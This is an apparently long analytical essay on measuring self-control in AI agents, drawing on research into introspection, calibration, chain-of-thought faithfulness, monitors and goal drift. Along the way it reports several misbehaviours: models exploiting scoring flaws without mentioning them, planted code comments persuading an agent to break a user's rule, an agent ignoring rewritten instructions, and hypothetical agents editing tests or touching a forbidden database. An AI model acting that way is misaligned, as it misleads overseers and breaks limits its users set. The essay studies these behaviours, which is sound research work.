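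The same training can also hide the ability. It teaches assistant models to refuse some requests, and often to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction responsible for refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it detected nothing.

A null result can still be informative if it bounds the size of any undetected effect, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes reporting such bounds. But all these experiments measure what models report about an injection. A better test of self-monitoring would disturb an agent halfway through a calculation and check whether it redid the disturbed step.

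### Confidence and accuracy

An agent that can identify its doubtful answers can focus on checking them. Researchers study this ability through calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format and could estimate whether their own proposed answers were true. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the raw model was well calibrated on one test, but that the training that turned it into an assistant made its calibration worse.

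Good calibration alone isn't enough for an agent to identify which answers to check. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and assigns 70% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes. A more useful model would assign 95% confidence to some answers and 30% to others, and its accuracy in each group would roughly match its confidence.

A model need not look inward to report its confidence accurately. It may have low confidence because the question is about an obscure village, and anyone reading the question could see that the village is obscure. Singh and colleagues found this problem in tests where models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models.

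Training can also discourage a model from using what it knows about its own uncertainty. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025), most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. The paper proposes announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, so that the score depends on whether the model acts on its confidence. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2 points from answering. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6, so it should say "I don't know".

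### Correcting one's own reasoning

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that asking a model to review its own reasoning often made its answers worse. GPT-4 correctly answered 95.5% of a set of primary-school mathematics questions. When told to look for problems in its answers and revise them, it scored 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported improvements, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing answers that were already right.

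Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its model R1 describes an early version, R1-Zero, that received rewards for correct answers and for using the required format. Nobody gave it examples of self-correction, but during training it began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, which helped it earn more reward.

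Models may also have the ability to correct themselves without using it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same errors in a user's message and in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models he tested often corrected the error in the user's message but continued from the same error in their own answer, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so the models could recognise the mistake but didn't start looking for it unprompted.

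LLM agents usually also get outside feedback, such as an error message when a program they run crashes. But the agent may still have to decide to run the test, notice that its last three fixes all failed, and conclude that its diagnosis was wrong. An agent that tests after every change only because it is following instructions is monitoring itself less than one that tests when it has reason to doubt its work.

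### What stated reasoning leaves out

A reasoning model's chain of thought looks like a record of self-monitoring. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how complete the record is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint had evidently changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

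The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

When a model's explanation of its answer doesn't mention a hint it was given, there are at least two possible reasons. The hint may have changed the answer without the model keeping track of its influence, which would be a failure of self-monitoring. Or the model may have represented the influence but left it out of the explanation, perhaps because training favoured answers that appear to be based on the question itself. Researchers can't tell which happened from the text alone. They would have to look inside the model for a representation of the hint's influence and test whether changing that representation affects what the model does next.

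A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, because it had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

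Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with the work of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often make up plausible explanations of their own behaviour. Someone who can't say how they keep their balance on a bicycle still corrects each wobble. Similarly, a model may catch a wrong sum even if it misdescribes how it adds, or miss the error even if it describes its method perfectly. Self-reports are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether a system corrects itself.

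However, a chain of thought also affects what the model writes next, because the model reads it back as it continues. If an agent writes "this contradicts step 2" and then redoes step 2, the sentence probably helped cause the correction. Deleting that sentence and letting the agent continue would show whether it did.

### Monitoring by a separate program

In many agents, much of the monitoring happens outside the model. A harness may stop repeated commands, and a second model may review the first one's code. Whether this counts as self-monitoring depends on whether the harness and the second model are considered part of the system, which also affects how to rank it.

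A system can count as monitoring itself even if its monitor is a separate program. Sloman describes a design by Catriona Kennedy in which several programs watch an operating system for intruders and also watch one another, so the group monitors itself completely even though no single program does. Each can repair a damaged program, including another monitor, by restoring its original code, so an intruder has to disable all of them at once.

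Farnsworth draws a system's boundary around whatever supplies its control, so he would count the rover's designers as part of the larger system. That boundary is too wide for judging the rover itself. If engineers on Earth notice a wrong turn and send a correction, they are controlling the rover, even if the rover and the engineers together correct their own mistakes.

A better test of self-monitoring is whom the monitor serves and what happens to its findings. Suppose a reviewing model checks code against the coding agent's own goal, and the agent uses its objections to change its plan. The reviewer then works as part of the agent, though the agent would lose this ability if someone removed the reviewer. Now suppose a company uses the same model to keep its agents away from customer records, and the model shuts down any run that opens one. The company has good reason to install it, but the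 agent never learns what it did wrong and cannot correct itself. The reviewer gives the company more control over the agent without increasing the agent's self-control.

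## Resistance to distraction: keeping a goal without becoming rigid

The fourth measure, resistance to distraction, is how well a system keeps to its goal despite irrelevant or manipulative input, while still changing course for good reasons. A measure of persistence alone would give a bullet the top score, because a bullet takes in no information about where it is going and so cannot be distracted.

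### The digger wasp

In *Elbow Room*, Dennett's example of persistence without good sense is a digger wasp called Sphex. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to the edge of her burrow, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version of the story, she repeated this forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour. Dennett uses it to describe a common fear that people are sphexish too and only seem to have free will.

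Real wasps are less rigid than the anecdote suggests. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did play the trick forty times on one wasp, but in another colony of the same species, wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after a few trials. In a much more systematic test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up searching for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

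The repetition may also have a purpose. Brockmann thought it was a sensible response to prey that easily gets stuck in the nest. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, found that some of them go inside to turn round, so they can't skip the visit. He also watched a wasp on a steep slope fail six times to grab her caterpillar before it slid away. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, braked it with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. The story of the repeating wasp still illustrates what rigidity would look like, but we need to know what a routine accomplishes before we call its repetition mindless.

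### Two rates

A better measure than persistence is how often a system changes course when it has a relevant reason to, minus how often it does so when it has an irrelevant one. The difference shows how well the system tells the two kinds of reason apart. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| System | Changes course for relevant reasons | Changes course for irrelevant reasons | Difference |
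|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| B | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Thermostat | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

System B discriminates best, although A responds to more of the relevant reasons. The thermostat scores zero even though nothing distracts it, because it never gives up its target temperature, even when everyone has left the house for a month. A system that tossed a coin to decide whether to change course would also score zero, with 50% on both rates, so testers should publish the two rates along with the difference.

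Which system is better depends on its surroundings. If 95 of every 100 messages an agent receives are irrelevant, A will on average change course wrongly 57 times and rightly 4.5 times, compared with 9.5 and 3.5 for B. Most people would prefer B. But if the relevant messages are warnings of a gas leak, A's false alarms may be worth tolerating.

The measure also requires someone to decide which reasons are relevant. A reason is relevant if it bears on the agent's goal or on the limits within which the agent may pursue it. The sender can matter as much as the content, since "stop work" is a good reason to stop when it comes from the agent's employer and usually a poor one when it comes from a stranger. An agent that obeys anyone who writes to it is under remote control, however flexible it looks. (The measure is close to what philosophers call reasons-responsiveness, which some of them treat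 as the core of free will.)

### Irrelevant text in a problem

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school mathematics problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24 with or without the added sentence, which compares the age of Claire's father twenty years ago with Jessica's age.

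The researchers made tens of thousands of such variants and gave them to OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3.5. Of the problems a model could solve in their original form, it solved at most 18% every time, whichever sentence was added. This standard is strict, because one wrong answer among a problem's many variants counts as a failure. The size of the numbers in the added sentence made little difference, but how much its wording overlapped with the problem's did. Telling the models they could ignore irrelevant information helped.

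The best recent models do much better. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on logic problems with up to 20 distractor rules, which share terms with the real premises but don't affect whether any conclusion follows. When the number of distractors rose from zero to 20, the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 99.7% to 98.8%, and that of GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting fell from 98.1% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 85.9% to 76.6%, and the smaller open model Qwen3-32B from 76.7% to 50.4%. Some answers changed from wrong to right when distractors were added, so some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance.

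Models are distracted more by text that looks relevant than by text that is obviously irrelevant. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added three kinds of distractor to 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 without distractors to 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history and 48.0 with a passage written to resemble the question. Even a careful reader would have to examine this last kind of passage before setting it aside, so the failure is in still relying on it afterwards. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

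More reasoning doesn't always help. In the noisy tests, Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the models' reasoning got longer. Giving models tools and letting them plan in several steps raised scores on the clean problems but lowered them on the noisy ones. A mistaken idea from a distractor could enter the plan and return at later steps. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that take both images and text. Versions trained to reason generally mentioned the distractors more often than the versions they were built from. Mentioning a distractor is harmless if the model then rejects it, but the reasoning versions also mentioned distractors more often in their wrong answers.

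Training can reduce distraction. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems with strong distractors, and the models improved even on kinds of problems unlike those in training.

All these experiments measure only how often models go wrong for irrelevant reasons. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, come closer to measuring both rates. They gave 16 openly available models chains of rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", stated that A holds, and asked whether the last link is true. In one set of problems, they added as many as 128 irrelevant rules, which don't change the right answer from "True". In another, they added a statement that contradicts a link in the middle of the chain, such as "B is false", and counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer.

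Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b all answered every problem correctly with 128 irrelevant rules, so a test of distraction alone would have ranked them equal. But across 320 contradictory problems each, Mistral gave the right answer once and Gemma never did, while gpt-oss-20b gave the right answer to 72.5% of the contradictory problems. If a wrong answer to a problem with irrelevant rules counts as changing course for an irrelevant reason, the difference between the rates is about zero for Mistral and Gemma, as it is for the thermostat, and about 72 points for gpt-oss-20b.

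These results may overstate how often the models miss contradictions. The prompt listed "Indeterminate" as a possible answer but did not include an instruction to use it when premises conflict. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so "True" is defensible. A fairer test would first explain that conflicting premises call for "Indeterminate".

### Longer inputs

Models may also lose accuracy simply because the input is long. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came at the beginning or end. When it was in the middle of 20 or 30 documents, GPT-3.5 could do worse than it did with no documents.

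That experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of distraction, since every extra document is also a possible distractor. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two. Their 20 distractor rules made a problem about 600 tokens longer, so they also tested Qwen3-32B on the original problems with 600 tokens of filler instead. Its accuracy was 76.7% on the original problems, 75.7% with the filler and 50.4% with the distractors. For this model, the content of the extra text caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

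Six hundred tokens is very little for an LLM agent, whose history may run to a hundred thousand. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du and colleagues, 2025) tested longer inputs and found that accuracy fell even when blank space replaced the irrelevant text. This loss is a lapse rather than a distraction, because blank space contains nothing that could draw the model toward another task. It can still make an agent abandon its goal if the goal was stated thousands of tokens earlier.

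### Drift over long runs

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment firm. They told an agent to manage a portfolio with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step the agent received market data and could buy and sell stocks. It also received news stories and emails from investors in favour of the other goal, none of which contained an order to switch. The researchers interpreted its behaviour using Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with goals if doing so yields useful predictions.

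The drift score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the agent with a copy that faced no pressure. If the copy put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited the goal and the agent under pressure put in 60%, the score is 0.2. When the researchers stated only that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With emissions as the goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The agents drifted much less when the researchers added that the stated goal was their only one and that they should ignore the other completely.

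The agents had more trouble when they had to change what they were doing. In a second experiment, they had instructions to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy new ones that didn't suit the goal.

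Part of what the researchers call drift is rigidity, because the agents kept doing what they had been doing. The length of the context alone explains little of the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same length, nearly all the drift scores were much lower. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

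*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, these models didn't drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently went back to the assigned goal. An agent that takes over a project from a weaker agent may therefore continue its mistakes, even if it wouldn't have made them itself.

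*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question in software projects. A coding agent received 12 requests in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of the ten runs at the start, but in all ten by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 hardly ever broke it. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, none of the three models drifted much from the rule.

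GPT-5 mini may not have been distracted. A comment warning of a security risk is a relevant reason for a programmer who cares about security, and training had probably given the model a similar priority. The model drifted from the user's rule, but it may have been persuaded to return to values it learned in training. The two-rate measure gives opposite results depending on whose goal the tester uses, so a published score should specify the goal.

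The result also matters for security, because anyone who can edit a project's files, not just the user, can plant instructions or arguments for an agent to read. In this experiment, such text eventually worked on GPT-5 mini every time. In Dennett's terms, an outsider who can do this reliably has a means of controlling the agent, even if the argument is good.

### Pushback from users

A user can also put pressure on a model just by doubting its answer. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues had ten models answer questions from seven classification tasks, then challenged each answer without new evidence. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%. These models are old, and current ones may be steadier.

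A model should reverse an answer that was wrong, so its overall reversal rate is hard to interpret without separate rates for right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a user challenges every answer. If the model reverses half of its answers regardless of whether they were right, it keeps 40 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones, for a total of 50 right. If it instead reverses 5% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, it keeps 76 and corrects 12, for a total of 88. In the second case, the model improves because the challenge prompts it to check its work.

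Even a bare "are you sure?" can be a relevant reason to recheck an answer. A teacher who asks a student this has usually noticed a mistake. If a model rechecks its sum, finds no error and repeats its answer, it has responded to the challenge without changing its answer because of the user's tone.

### Temptation

People also abandon their goals when nobody is pressing them to. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie studied why people and other animals choose a smaller reward that comes sooner over a larger one that comes later, even when they had planned to wait. Dennett draws on this work in *Freedom Evolves*. Ainslie's explanation is that the value of a reward falls with delay roughly according to the formula

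V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k sets how fast its value falls.

Suppose k is 1 per day, and someone can choose between a reward of 50 on day 10 and a reward of 100 on day 13. On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 50/11 ≈ 4.5 and the larger one 100/14 ≈ 7.1, so the person plans to wait. On day 10, the smaller reward is worth 50 and the larger one only 100/4 = 25, so the person takes the smaller one. The preference reverses on day 8, when both are worth about 16.7, even though only the time left until each reward has changed.

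The discount factor used in reinforcement learning doesn't produce such reversals. With a factor of 0.9 per day, waiting three more days always multiplies a reward's value by 0.73, so the larger reward is worth 73 for every 50 of the smaller one, whether the choice is immediate or ten days away.

Someone who expects a reversal can prepare for it, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. In 1974 Ainslie reported that some pigeons learned to peck a key whose only effect was to prevent them from later choosing the small, quick reward. People can also make a personal rule. If a drinker treats tonight's choice as deciding what he will do every later night, he weighs one evening's pleasure against many sober mornings, which makes the drink easier to refuse.

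Language models have no obvious counterpart to the pigeon's food. Researchers can ask a model whether it would prefer $50 today or $100 next month, and its answers may resemble human ones because it learned from human writing, but it never receives the money. Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of finishing early did depend on the end of its context window getting nearer, but that end was a limit on its work rather than a reward.

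An LLM agent can nevertheless behave as if it were tempted. It might plan to repair a faulty calculation and then, halfway through, edit the test so that the fault no longer shows. We would have to rule out simpler explanations before calling this temptation in Ainslie's sense. The agent may have discovered that the repair was harder than it looked, which is a reason to reconsider. Or it may have learned in training to take any shortcut that makes a test pass, in which case its preference never reversed. The drift experiments don't settle whether agents are tempted in this sense, because their agents kept receiving new messages.

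A better experiment would have the agent choose between the quick fix and the proper repair in advance, with full information about both, and then offer the quick fix again when it was one command away. If the agent regularly switched without learning anything new, its choices would show the pattern Ainslie described. The experimenter could also let the agent lock the test file beforehand. An agent that locked it only when it was likely to give in later would be managing its own future behaviour, much as the pigeons did.

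### Persisting past a limit

An agent can also hold on to its goal too firmly. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to get a program running without touching the customer database, and the agent finds that the program won't run unless a record there changes. If the agent changes the record, it persists with its goal but breaks a limit the user set. On the two-rate measure, this counts as ignoring a relevant reason to stop and ask.

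An assigned goal also ends when the person who assigned it replaces it. In the tests by Menon and colleagues, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to its profit goal through 30 steps of contrary messages. But when the researchers rewrote its instructions after 15 steps to make lower emissions the goal, it consistently went on maximising profit.

The researchers had changed the original instructions without announcing it, so the agent now appeared to have been working against its instructions from the start. A person might well be confused by this too. However, the version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts usually adopted the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. An agent could have noticed the mismatch by checking its instructions against what it was doing.

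Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may create new dangers. An agent that keeps to its goal could sustain a long deception that a drifting agent couldn't, and it might also resist correction. Testers should therefore report responses to orders to stop separately from responses to other relevant reasons. System B in the table misses 30% of the relevant reasons it receives, and its score would be the same if all the reasons it missed were orders to stop.

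## Whether the four measures yield one ranking of AI systems

An agent may plan far ahead but be easy to distract, or catch its own mistakes but overlook most of its options. To say that one agent has more self-control than another overall, we need a way to combine the four measures, or evidence that they rise and fall together.

### Published ratings and profiles

*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) rates a smart thermostat, an LLM, a dog and a human on five capacities: reason-responsiveness, value alignment (keeping decisions consistent with one's own goals and principles), rational deliberation, self-evaluation and autonomy. The human gets "high" on all five. The LLM gets "high" on everything except autonomy, where it gets "medium". The dog gets "medium" on everything except self-evaluation, where it gets "low". The thermostat gets "low" for autonomy and "limited" for the rest. Porter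 also rates overall capacity for moral agency, giving the thermostat "none", the dog "low", the LLM "medium" and the human "high".

The human does at least as well as the LLM on every capacity, and the LLM at least as well as the dog, so those three can be ranked without weighting the capacities. But Porter offers the matrix as an illustration and supports it with brief descriptions of each system, such as that dogs can follow learned rules. The experiments tested only language models (GPT-4, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus).

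In the experiments, a self-driving car must either hit two pedestrians or drive off a cliff and kill its one passenger. Each model scored both outcomes from −100 to +100 and chose one. All four sacrificed the passenger. When Porter said the passenger was the model's mother, all four chose to hit the pedestrians. Porter then raised the number of pedestrians until each model would sacrifice its mother, and repeated this with friends pleading with the model. The pleading raised the required number from 3 to 5 for o1-preview, from 8 to 10 for GPT-4, from 5 to 30 for Claude Opus, and from 20 to 500 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Porter asked the models to review their decisions, all four found inconsistencies and two proposed changes to their moral framework.

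Porter counts these shifts as evidence of reason-responsiveness. But the pleading put no more lives at risk, so on the two-rate measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jump to 500 looks more like a failure to resist pressure. Porter reports that the models, on review, recognised that social pressure had unduly influenced them. But they reviewed their decisions only because Porter told them to look for inconsistencies, so their review is weak support for a "high" rating for self-evaluation. The scores also may not have guided the choices. With friends pleading, GPT-4 gave both outcomes −100 and still picked one, and o1-preview gave one outcome −175 on a scale with a minimum of −100.

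The order of the LLM and the dog also depends on which capacities Porter included. A dog can find food and run from danger without help, while a bare language model can only produce text. With an extra row for acting in the physical world, the dog would score higher than the LLM on that capacity and lower on others.

In a 2015 Aeon essay, the philosopher Stephen Cave proposed a "freedom quotient" for people, modelled on the intelligence quotient. It would reflect how well someone generates options, chooses between them and carries out the choice. An intelligence quotient measures a person's standing relative to other people, with the average set at 100. A freedom quotient for machines would also need a comparison group, and it is unclear which systems belong in it. If a million thermostats were added to the group, every coding agent's quotient would rise even though the agents had not changed.

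Other researchers describe AI systems with several scores and don't add them up. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks certain states and maintains them when something disturbs them. At a higher level, it works out the value of the outcomes its actions would have.
- Autonomy: it can start acting without someone activating it, and it relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
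- Efficacy: it can affect the world without a human carrying out its actions.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, which may require the ability to reflect on those reasons and endorse or reject them.

Dung treats a system's agency as a point in a space with these five dimensions, and doesn't assume that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency. One of his examples is a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes but has high values on every dimension except efficacy. An average of the five could rank this person below a robot that moves around freely but reasons poorly, and few people would accept that as a comparison of free will.

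Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) to draw up "agentic profiles" of different kinds of AI agent. They argue that each dimension raises its own governance questions. A regulator who saw only a total score could not tell an agent that needs limits on its access to the outside world from one that needs closer supervision. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, also suggests thinking of agency as having several dimensions, each more or less developed.

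None of these lists matches the four measures. Dung includes planning, and his account of intentionality involves some self-monitoring, but he has no separate dimension for resisting distraction. Two researchers who start from different lists could therefore agree on every fact about two agents and still rank them differently.

### Dominance

Dominance is one way to rank systems without weighing the measures against each other. A system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. The scores in this table are made up for illustration.

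| System | Planning horizon | Range of options | Self-monitoring | Resistance to distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Agent B | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Thermostat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents dominate the thermostat. Neither agent dominates the other, because A is ahead on planning horizon and resistance while B is ahead on options and self-monitoring. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order. If one system dominates a second and the second dominates a third, the first also dominates the third, but some pairs cannot be ranked. More testing would not rank A and B, since the table already gives all their scores.

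A dominant system has the higher weighted average with any positive weights. But dominance is hard to establish when the scores are uncertain. If we are 90% sure that one system is ahead on each measure separately, and errors are independent across measures, the chance that it is ahead on all four is 0.9 to the power 4, or about 66%.

Dominance also depends on which measures we include. If we added the number of years a system can run without repair, the thermostat might score higher than both agents, and they would no longer dominate it. Durability has little to do with self-control, so we can leave it out. It is harder to justify leaving out privacy of thought or the choice of one's own goals, both of which mattered to Dennett.

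### Weights and scales

We could rank A and B by averaging their scores. With equal weights, B leads by 5.75 to 5.5. If planning horizon counts for 40% and each other measure for 20%, A leads by 6.0 to 5.6. If the other three measures share the remaining weight equally, A leads when planning horizon counts for more than 4/13 of the total, or about 31%.

Dennett's account gives no basis for choosing a weight of 25% over 40%. Someone could choose weights to suit a particular job. For a week of unattended work, for instance, planning horizon and resistance to distraction might matter most. But the resulting average would measure an agent's usefulness for that job, and another employer could reasonably rank the same agents in the opposite order.

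Even if everyone agreed on the weights, the average might mean little. If only the order of the scores carries information, as on the Mohs scale of hardness, the scores are ordinal and we can replace them with any other numbers in the same order. Squaring the planning-horizon scores turns 8, 5 and 0 into 64, 25 and 0, which keeps A first, B second and the thermostat last on that measure. But with equal weights, A now leads B by 19.5 to 10.75 instead of trailing it. A also takes the lead, by 5.75 to 5.25, if we keep a scale of 0 to 10 and change A's 8 to 9 and B's 5 to 3.

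Some of the measures have natural units, but that doesn't settle how to combine them. We could score a planning horizon by its length in hours or by the number of times it has doubled from some starting point. An agent that can reliably bring about 256 distinct results has 16 times as many as an agent that can bring about 16, but only twice as much empowerment when measured in bits (8 compared with 4). Neither way of counting is wrong, and they can produce different averages.

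Multiplying the scores removes the effect of the unit. If we measure the planning horizon in minutes instead of hours, every product becomes 60 times as large and the order stays the same. But we still have to decide how much a longer horizon is worth. The product for A is 8 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 672 and for B it is 5 × 8 × 6 × 4 = 960, so B leads. If we square the planning-horizon scores, A gets 5,376 and B gets 4,800, which puts A ahead again. Multiplication also gives any system with a single zero a total of zero, however well it does on the other measures.

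We could avoid such numbers by ranking one agent above another if it wins on more measures. A and B then tie, with two wins each. With three agents, this method can produce a cycle. Suppose the order from best to worst is X, Y, Z on planning horizon, Y, Z, X on options, and Z, X, Y on self-monitoring, and all three tie on resistance. X then beats Y on two measures, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so no agent comes first.

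### Separate features

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman would see a problem with a single ranking even before anyone assigns scores. *How to dispose of the free will issue* (1993), which first circulated in the electronic newsletter AIList Digest (1988), disputes the assumption that there is one well-defined distinction between systems that choose freely and systems that don't. Sloman argues that someone who examines possible designs for intelligent agents in detail finds many smaller distinctions instead.

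Sloman lists about a dozen distinctions between agents and accepts that they overlap. Some agents can store and compare several motives at once, while others have only one at a time. An agent's motives may all derive from a single top-level goal, such as winning a game, or have independent sources, such as thirst and curiosity. Experience may change how an agent generates and compares its motives, or these mechanisms may stay fixed for life. Some agents can also examine and deliberately change the mechanisms.

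Each distinction defines its own notion of freedom, which Sloman writes as free(1), free(2), free(3) and so on. If a system is free in one of these senses but not in another, he thinks there is no answer to whether it is really free. A cat, for example, has several independent sources of motivation but can't invent a new notation for thinking about its surroundings, while a coding agent can invent a notation but gets its main goal from a user.

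Sloman argued against a sharp line between free and unfree, not against a scale of degrees. His argument still poses a problem for any single scale, because some of his distinctions have no freer side. For example, one system might settle conflicts between its goals by adding up numbers, and another by applying rules, some built in and some learned. Neither method is obviously freer than the other, so a table of scores can't represent the difference between them.

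But his argument leaves room for some rankings. He compares asking what has free will to asking what is alive. Asking what is alive may be fine, he says, when we contrast trees, mice and people with stones and rivers, but it becomes pointless when we include viruses and complex molecules. Similarly, a design can rank above another if it has all of the other's relevant abilities and more, but there is no answer when each has a relevant ability the other lacks.

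Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* later gave similar advice, to replace questions about consciousness as a single thing with many questions about particular capabilities. A sleepwalker who gets dressed, opens a door and walks downstairs must have seen the clothes, the handle and the stairs. Most people would say that anyone who sees things is conscious, and also that anyone who is asleep is not. We can find out what the sleepwalker detects, remembers and controls without deciding whether the sleepwalker is conscious.

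Researchers have also argued against ranking animal species on one scale from less to more conscious. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton propose five dimensions instead: richness of perception, richness of evaluation (how finely experiences differ in how good or bad they feel), unity at a given time, continuity over time, and awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. Even richness of perception doesn't yield one number, because a species may have a rich sense of smell and poor sight. Dung cites their paper as having a rationale similar to his own.

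### Correlated measures

The best reply is that separate abilities can still be correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, which he attributed to a general ability. Psychologists still argue about what causes the pattern, but a summary score can be useful anyway because it helps predict how someone will do on a test they haven't taken. Dung similarly expects planning over long periods to correlate strongly with the general intelligence of animals and AI systems.

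Correlation also makes dominance more common. Imagine picking two systems at random from a population whose scores on each measure follow a bell curve. If the four measures are unrelated, the chance that one system dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. If every pair of measures has a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to 40%. (At that correlation, and with scores that follow bell curves jointly, the chance that a given system leads on all n measures is 1/(n + 1), which is 1/5 for four measures. Either system could be the leader, so the total is 2/5.)

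The four measures probably correlate to some degree among LLM agents. Planning, comparing options and catching errors all draw on the same network, so a larger or better-trained model may improve on several measures at once. However, the evidence for the four measures comes from separate experiments on different models, which can't establish how strongly the measures correlate. To find out, researchers would have to test many agents on all four under the same conditions.

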